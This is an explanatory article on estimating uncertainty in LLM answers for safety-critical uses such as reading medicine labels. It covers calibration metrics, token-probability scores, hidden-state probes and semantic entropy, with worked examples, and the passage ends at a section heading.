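# Runtime Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Outputs in Safety-Critical Systems

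## What is runtime uncertainty, and how is an estimate of it judged?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece from a probability distribution over what comes next. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. A runtime uncertainty estimate is a number or signal that a system produces with an answer, during operation, to indicate how likely that answer is to be wrong. Such estimates matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill someone or seriously damage property or the environment.

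Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision participants a phone app that describes photographs, which they used for two weeks in late 2024. The app ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, and participants used it for tasks such as identifying medicines and confirming doses. Of the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photographs, the app got 22.2% wholly or partly wrong. For questions about printed text the figure was 34.6%, and the errors were small and specific, such as confusing a 100 mg dose with a 200 mg one. The app declined to answer 10.8% of the questions, but with printed text it declined mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. When the print was unreadable, it answered anyway in a confident tone, so its refusals were a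 poor indication of whether it could read a label.

A person who cannot see the label cannot easily catch such an error. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of conversational apps of this kind, one blind user trusted package text, assuming "the app would not invent information". Others asked a sighted person for help with anything involving medication.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer systems read better. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) reports that a reader rebuilt with better image cropping, a small vision-language model and a check on numbers recovered 67% of medicines from the same photographs, up from 8%, with no unsafe output. It still recovered only 20 of 45 medicines from handwriting. Confident misreadings also still occur. In *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026), a feasibility study in rural Bangladesh,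 a prescription-reading app accepted a syrup labelled "Napa" as morphine and issued three false warnings about morphine interactions.

### Why a probable sentence can be false

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

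P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has to complete "each tablet contains" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "100 mg" and 0.3 to "200 mg". These probabilities reflect how typical each continuation is, given the training data and whatever the model has extracted from the photograph, but no step checks the finished sentence against the label.

The resulting error is usually called a hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A misread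 medicine label is intrinsic because the right answer was in the photograph. Some researchers also use the narrower term confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that are arbitrary because they lack supporting knowledge, and that often differ from one attempt to the next.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that language models would generate errors even if every sentence in their training text were true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. A model that generated only valid statements would also classify statements well, so poor classification implies errors in generation. The rate of generated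 errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

A model can learn to tell correct spelling and grammar from errors because both follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. For facts like these, the bound can be stated as a number. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

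Later training stages remove many of these errors, and current assistants can also search the web or run code. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that a model can still misread a source it retrieves, so tools change where errors occur but do not eliminate them. They also note that a fabricated reference reads as fluently as a real one. An answer's tone is therefore poor evidence of its reliability, which has to be estimated from something else.

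### An average rate and an estimate for one answer

Developers measure a system's design-time error rate by running it on a test set before release and counting the mistakes. The Bangladeshi app wrongly accepted two of 89 test lines, or about 2%. A clinic needs that figure to decide whether to adopt the app, but it is nearly useless to a patient with one prescription, because it applies equally to the line the app read correctly and the line it misread as morphine.

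A runtime estimate is useful because it varies from one answer to the next. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that examines retinal scans for disease. A doctor would probably act differently on a 0.1% chance of disease than on a 30% chance, but a yes-or-no classifier would label both patients healthy.

Confidence is nearly, but not exactly, the opposite of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as how widely the possible answers to a question spread, and confidence as a property of one particular answer. If a model spreads its probability over forty drug names, with a third of it on a single name, uncertainty is high even though that name is much more probable than any other. Most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably,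 and in practice low confidence in the given answer serves as the warning.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing which country is meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, written for industries such as shipping and energy, gives the example of a model whose training data end in 2023. The model will still produce a plausible answer about the emission standards for ships in 2025. Newer data would fill this gap in its knowledge.

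The difference matters because the remedies differ. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and a gap in knowledge calls for a search or for a person who knows. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the standard way to separate the two mathematically. Imagine many models θ, all compatible with the same training data, and let H be entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. For a question x and answer y,

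H(average of p(y | x, θ)) = average of H(p(y | x, θ)) + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the spread inside each model, which counts as aleatoric. The mutual information I measures how much the models differ from one another, which counts as epistemic. Suppose there are two models and two possible answers, A and B. If each model gives 50% to each answer, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of A and the other is certain of B, the total is also one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

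Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is hard for a deployed LLM. The last term of the formula measures disagreement between models, so with only one model it is zero, and the model's ignorance is counted as noise in the question. Researchers therefore use proxies. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on what further information the system can get. Uncertainty from a blurred photograph is aleatoric if that photograph is all there is, but an app that can ask for a second picture may be able to remove it.

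### Why free text is harder than classification

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, and the probability it assigns to its choice could serve as an imperfect confidence score. Rudner and Toner note that models are trained more for accurate outputs than for well-calibrated probabilities, and that a digit classifier shown a squashed insect must still divide its full probability among the ten digits.

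For free text, it is difficult even to decide what the probability refers to. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with the same meaning. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely string has a probability of only 0.4, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.9. Long answers can also be right in one line and wrong in the next. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues needed a separate category for replies such as cooking instructions with a wrong temperature, and a single score for the whole reply would not show the user which line to doubt. Whether an answer is right can also depend on context. DNV gives the example of asking what to do when a pig is stuck in a pipe, which in the oil industry is a question about a pipeline inspection gauge.

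This affects the evaluation as well as the estimate, because checking a confidence score requires first marking the answer right or wrong. Studies do this with human graders, other LLMs or word overlap with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of grading method strongly affects an experiment's conclusions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once the marks exist, an estimate can be good or bad in two largely separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual correctness. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when

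P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 are right. Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values.

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort n answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin Bₘ take the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

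ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers carry a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of these are right, so the accuracy in that bin is 45/60 = 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The other 40 carry a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so the accuracy is 24/40 = 0.6 and there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15.

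A constant score can be perfectly calibrated on these answers and still be unable to separate wrong answers from right ones. The model was right 69 times in 100. If this design-time success rate, 0.69, replaces both scores on every answer, all the answers fall into one bin whose accuracy is also 0.69, so the ECE is zero.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, shows that the constant does not separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The original scores put 720 of them in the correct order, tie on 1,059 and reverse 360, so their AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58. This is weak, but better than the constant's 0.5.

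The Brier score responds to both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better. The table shows the measures for the original scores, the constant, and a corrected version that changes every 0.9 to 0.75 and keeps the other scores the same.

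| Confidence attached to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate when answering 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 0.69 for all | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 | 31% (random choice of 60) |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 | 25% |

The Brier score is better for the useless constant than for the original scores, because the harm from overconfidence outweighs the small gain from sorting. It is best for the corrected scores. The correction did not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Poor calibration can therefore often be corrected afterwards, given enough labelled examples, whereas poor discrimination needs a better signal.

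ECE and AUROC can both be misleading. Lin and colleagues note that ECE varies with the number and width of the bins, enough to change which method scores best. An overconfident group can also cancel out an underconfident one inside a wide bin. If long answers are wrong more often, a score that merely tracks length will seem to detect errors when judged by AUROC.

### Error rate against answer rate

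A user mostly needs to know which answers to act on. The simplest policy sets a threshold and abstains below it, either declining to answer or passing the case to a person. With N questions, C right answers given and E wrong ones, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the standard pair of measures:

answer rate = (C + E) / N  
error rate among answers = E / (C + E)

Many papers call the answer rate coverage and the error rate among the answers given selective risk. In the example, answering every question gives an error rate of 31%. Answering only when the score is 0.9 lowers the answer rate to 60% and the error rate to 25%. With the constant score, any threshold admits either every answer or none.

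Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of error rate against answer rate. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes AURC by ranking the answers from most to least confident, taking the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to all N, and averaging these rates. Because a model that makes more mistakes has a larger area regardless of how good its scores are, some studies subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give.

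The curve guards against the common mistake of treating a drop in wrong answers as a gain in reliability when the system is only answering less often. Withholding 40 of the 100 answers at random lowers the expected number of wrong ones from 31 to about 19, but the remaining answers are no more reliable. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at equal answer rates. Plain accuracy misleads in the other direction, by favouring systems that answer more. Kalai and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Yet o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

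How much error is tolerable depends on the harm it does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the 60 answers at 0.9 earn 45 points and lose 45, for the same total of zero as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA with an equivalent scoring rule written into each question. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

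An operator who has promised an error rate of, say, 5% also needs the chosen threshold to produce that rate on new cases, which good average calibration does not ensure. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports a target calibration error, which is the average difference between a series of target error rates and the rates measured on test data when the threshold is set for each target. This metric covers only the test data, and estimates can fail on ambiguous questions or when the cases change.

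### What the estimator can see

The choice of method depends first on access to the model. DNV distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, such as through a commercial interface, the user can only send and receive text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities or embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. White-box access exposes the whole model, including its activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each token. An app developer who rents a model and receives only text can ask the same question several times and compare the replies, or ask the model how sure it is, but cannot look up the probability the model gave to "100" when the label said "200". The methods also differ in cost.

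## What do token probabilities and internal activations show?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a program with access to those probabilities can score an answer without generating more text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes the standard scores of this kind as low-compute methods that need one pass through the model and no extra training. A program can also read the model's internal activations while the model writes a single answer, but turning them into an uncertainty estimate usually takes a training set.

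### Four scores from the same numbers

The probability of the t-th token, given the question x and all earlier tokens, is pₜ. The sequence probability of an answer y with T tokens is the product described earlier, P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6 give 0.41. Every factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. A 20-token answer with 0.95 on each token has a sequence probability of only 0.36, which ranks it below the four-token answer even though its typical token is much more probable. Asking for the same fact in a full sentence instead of a single word would lower the score in the same way.

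The length-normalised probability removes this effect by taking the geometric mean:

P(y | x)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

The four-token answer now scores 0.80 and the 20-token answer 0.95. Perplexity is the inverse of this score, 1.25 for the shorter answer, so sorting answers by perplexity gives the same ranking in reverse order. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty.

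Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. If a 20-token instruction about a medicine has 19 tokens with probability 0.99 and a dose token with probability 0.5, the geometric mean is still 0.96. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that try to avoid this by scoring each claim in the answer separately or by giving more weight to the tokens that carry its meaning.

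Mean token entropy uses the alternatives as well as the chosen token. With v running over the whole vocabulary,

mean token entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

When a model generates a token with probability 0.6, the entropy at that step depends on how the remaining 0.4 is distributed. Entropy is 0.97 bits if one other token has all of it and 3.1 bits if forty other tokens have 0.01 each. Sequence probability and perplexity are the same in both cases.

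### Doubt about wording and doubt about the fact

None of these scores shows what the model was uncertain about. The 0.6 in the example could belong to the number on a label, or to an opening word that had several good substitutes. Splitting probability among phrasings makes a well-supported answer look doubtful, as with the three versions of "Paris" earlier. This happens often. Liang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 3,000 trivia questions from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For 59% to 67% of the questions, the models expressed the same answer in different words, and the amount of this variation was only weakly related to whether the model was right.

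Multiple choice largely removes the problem, because each answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration markedly worse. The model could compare the listed options, but it was much worse at recognising that none of them was right.

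When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its final answer is conditional on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the dose is 100 mg", the model only has to copy the figure, and "100" may get a probability near 1 even if the earlier steps were unreliable. A low score on the crucial token is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is doubtful than a high score is that it is right.

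### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the wording problem by asking the model a second question. They showed it the original question and its own proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. The program reads this probability from the distribution over the next token, whereas with stated confidence the model writes the figure itself.

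The tests of P(True) covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and Python code. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, although its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones improved less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Including five sampled answers in the prompt helped further with short answers but less with code and long solutions, and it required generating several answers instead of one.

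The method's weakness is that the same model writes and grades the answer. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. A model's own mistakes tend to resemble answers it would accept as correct. These results date from 2022 and come from models without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they establish the method but provide little evidence of how well it works on current products.

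### What post-training does to the probabilities

That further training, called post-training, often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes responses that people rate highly more probable. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward, and the resulting probabilities no longer track how often the model is right. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that one RLHF model was very poorly calibrated.

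A single correction largely repaired it. The model's last step turns a raw score zᵢ for each option into a probability, and dividing the scores by a temperature τ flattens the result:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

With two options at 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to 0.76 without changing which option is favoured. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions, which suggests that this training had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature setting can correct. Later assistants have had much more reinforcement learning, so an operator should measure calibration on the model in use before treating a token probability as a chance of being right.

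Ou and colleagues found that larger models gave lower uncertainty estimates across the methods they could test. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore let through too many answers from a larger one.

### Probes on internal activations

Before it produces any probability, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as its input. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

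P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, a developer has the model answer questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the response. The developer then fits w and b to predict the marks, without changing the language model. In use, the probe adds only a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed. Most of the effort goes into collecting the marked responses.

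More elaborate classifiers add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on models stored at reduced numerical precision, and the two differed by at most 0.01 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The probes scored 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. The HaluEval scores are so close to perfect that the right and wrong answers there may differ in some easily detected way besides their truth.

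*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why simple probes work. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, the hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers differed mainly in their averages, along a single direction. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. A plain logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. The experiments used paired examples under controlled conditions, and the paper limits its claims to that setting.

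### Training a probe without right answers

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replaced the marks with a label computed from the model's own answers. Semantic entropy measures how far several sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. For each training question, they saved the hidden state of one answer, sampled ten more, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained the probe to predict that label from the hidden state. Computing semantic entropy directly takes five to ten times as much computation per query, but the trained probe needs no repeated answers.

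The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. They did nearly as well when applied to the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question or send it elsewhere before generating an answer.

One experiment tested whether the probe was responding to the model's uncertainty or only to the type of question. With no supporting text, Llama-2-7B answered 26% of trivia questions correctly, and for most of the questions the probe estimated the probability of high semantic entropy at about 0.9. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, accuracy rose to 78% and the probe's estimates fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

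The evidence was less clear on biomedical questions. Many of them have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising the question type. Using semantic entropy as the label also means that even a probe that predicts it perfectly will miss an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because semantic entropy is then low.

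### How far probes transfer

Probes often fail on questions unlike those they were trained on, and deployed systems encounter such questions. Kadavath and colleagues found an early example with P(IK), short for "I know", which they trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Unlike a modern probe, P(IK) required retraining the whole network. Trained on trivia, it scored an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.69 on Python, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on story completion. Adding arithmetic, Python and story completion to the training data raised the score on word problems to 0.75, even though the training data still contained no word problems.

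The gap persists in newer work. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examines detectors built on individual neurons across six subject areas. The detectors' AUROC averaged 0.783 within a subject but 0.563, not far above chance, when they were applied to another. The gap appeared in every model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a method that adds a few trainable inputs to a frozen model. On Google's Gemma 3 12B, both this method and an ordinary linear probe performed poorly when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

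One likely cause is that a probe trained on correctness labels learns which topics the model is bad at, and those differ between datasets. Kossen and colleagues suggest this as a reason their semantic entropy probes transferred better. On a task absent from training, these probes beat probes trained on correctness by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC across several Llama, Mistral and Phi models. On familiar tasks, the two kinds performed about equally well. Sampling repeated answers still gave better results than either.

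A probe may rank questions well in a new domain but assign them inaccurate probabilities. The P(IK) classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but its Brier score there was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when it was also trained on arithmetic. A clinic that buys a probe with a preset threshold therefore needs to test it on the clinic's own cases, even if the published AUROC is high.

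### Where in the network the signal lies

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues compared four places where a program can look for uncertainty. A transformer, the design behind current LLMs, passes each token's hidden state through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network processes it, and both add their results to the hidden state. The model then converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token. Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces multiple answers, and a program can compare their meanings.

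Each step discards information. Adding the updates together hides what each component contributed, turning the state into probabilities loses its overall magnitude, and grouping answers by meaning loses their wording. An earlier stage therefore contains at least as much information as a later one, although a particular estimator may fail to use that information.

To measure how much the discarded information matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They began with features from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, the hidden state of the last answer token, and finally attention patterns and the sizes of the layer updates. They used 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (short questions about people and things) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and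 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

| Information given to the classifier | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of 20 samples | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
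| Plus attention and layer updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

Each row includes everything above it, so 0.908 is the score for the hidden state combined with the signals in the earlier rows. Adding the hidden state to a system that already draws 20 samples improves the score only slightly, and hardly at all on MMLU.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hidden state helped most with confident errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. These errors matter most for safety, but every classifier still got worse at finding errors as the model's confidence rose.

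Adding the hidden state also helped the instruction-tuned Qwen more than its base version. On PopQA, it raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.965 for the tuned model, but only from 0.906 to 0.912 for the base model. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the older finding that post-training alters what token probabilities mean.

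Standard scores left some of the available signal unused. Mean token entropy, semantic entropy and two activation-based estimators each did no better than the classifier trained on the corresponding information. A ready-made formula is easier to deploy, but a developer with a few thousand labeled answers from the intended use can probably do better by training a classifier.

### Which providers expose the numbers

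An operator who runs an open model such as Qwen or Llama has the white-box access that probes need. Customers of commercial models often cannot read even the token probabilities, which some APIs return as logarithms called "logprobs".

The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to using Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field as always empty. According to the English edition, the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields instead of returning an error. A monitor that relies on token probabilities should therefore check that it has received them.

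Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. Developers have reported some details on the company's forum. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not returned token probabilities since the first of them, o1-preview. Later models did so with reasoning switched off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer received them in that mode but got an empty list after requiring the answer in a fixed data format, which is how many applications would request a classification. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a test with reasoning off returned probabilities from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. These reports do not cover the GPT-6 models.

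In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone replying to Jiri_Podivin said that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible route did not yet support the `logprobs` field. This does not show what Google's own interface returns.

A customer without access to a model's internals can still run a probe on a different model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a system in which a second, open model processes the finished text and a linear probe examines that model's hidden states. Its tests included two generators with closed weights. On HaluEval's question-answering task, which the probes were not trained on, they scored 0.837 to 0.943, well above the 0.563 that the neuron-based detectors averaged on unfamiliar subjects. The task may explain part of the difference. These probes test whether a supplied source supports the answer, and the signs of that may vary less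 across subjects than the signs of gaps in a model's knowledge.

The observer model has no access to the first model's uncertainty, and the experiments did not measure how much this reduces accuracy. Each probe also works with only one observer model, layer and numerical precision, so replacing the observer requires extracting the hidden states again and fitting a new probe. The default threshold was already inaccurate on familiar data and was even less accurate on the new task.

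## What does disagreement between repeated answers show?

A customer who receives only text from a model can still ask it the same question several times. Because the model draws tokens at random, its answers may differ. They should agree in meaning when the model has learned the answer and vary when it is making up a plausible one. Semantic entropy measures this variation. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) refined it and tested it on a larger scale.

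### From ten answers to one number

A program first samples several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to vary. At a temperature near zero, which removes most of the randomness, the answers would be almost identical whatever the model had learned.

It then groups answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong in the same group. "5 mg" and "5 mg, but never with alcohol" do not, because the first does not entail the second. A separate language model usually checks for entailment.

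Finally, the program computes entropy over the groups. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug dose ten times. Seven answers give 5 mg, two give 10 mg and one gives 50 mg:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when all ten answers give the same dose, even a wrong one, and 2.30 when all ten give different doses. An entropy computed over exact strings would be 2.30 whenever all ten answers were worded differently, even if they all gave the same dose.

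Entropy is calculated from all the sampled answers to a question, so it would be 0.80 whether a patient was told 50 mg or 5 mg. The share of samples that match the given answer distinguishes the two cases, at 0.1 for 50 mg and 0.7 for 5 mg. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) found in *Generating with Confidence* that scores for a particular answer predict its correctness more reliably than scores for the question as a whole.

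The original version of semantic entropy adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. The example uses the discrete version, which only counts answers and so doesn't need token probabilities. The two versions perform about equally well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares them on Google's Gemma-7B, and their AUROCs differ by at most 0.005 on five sets of questions.

Small samples can miss an alternative answer. A dose that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that discrete semantic entropy tends to underestimate the true entropy.

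### The Nature experiments

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which are errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct KRAS mutation, G12C, and sometimes named G12D.

They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, and one more at low temperature, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong. GPT-3.5 decided which answers meant the same thing.

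Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the model's hidden state. The probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training on labelled answers.

These models date from 2023, and they answered without the passages that came with some of the questions because they made too few errors when given the passages. A system that retrieves documents before answering may therefore produce a different mix of errors. According to the paper, the method also "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", for example when a model has learned a common misconception.

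### Finding the doubtful line in a long answer

Two correct biographies of the same person may mention different facts, so comparing the full texts would exaggerate the uncertainty. Regenerating one sentence at a time has a similar problem, because the model may replace a sentence about the person's family with one about their career.

Farquhar and colleagues solved this by using a model to split the text into factual claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The original model then answers each question three times. For each question, the program computes semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

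They tested the method on 21 biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. It had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim. With about seven claims per biography, the method needs nearly 130 extra answers per biography, besides the calls that extract claims and write questions.

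SelfCheckGPT is an earlier method that skips the questions and compares each sentence directly with other complete answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about individuals, and sampled 20 alternatives to each. They tried five ways of measuring support for a sentence:

- similarity between sentences, computed by matching the embeddings of their individual tokens (a measure called BERTScore)
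- automatically generated quiz questions
- word counts
- an entailment model
- asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no

The yes-or-no version was best at finding inaccurate sentences. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 93.4 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for the entailment model and 83.2 for average token probability. Random guessing would score 73, because people had marked 73% of the sentences inaccurate. On the harder task of finding major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, the best version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random guessing.

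### Counting and comparing meanings

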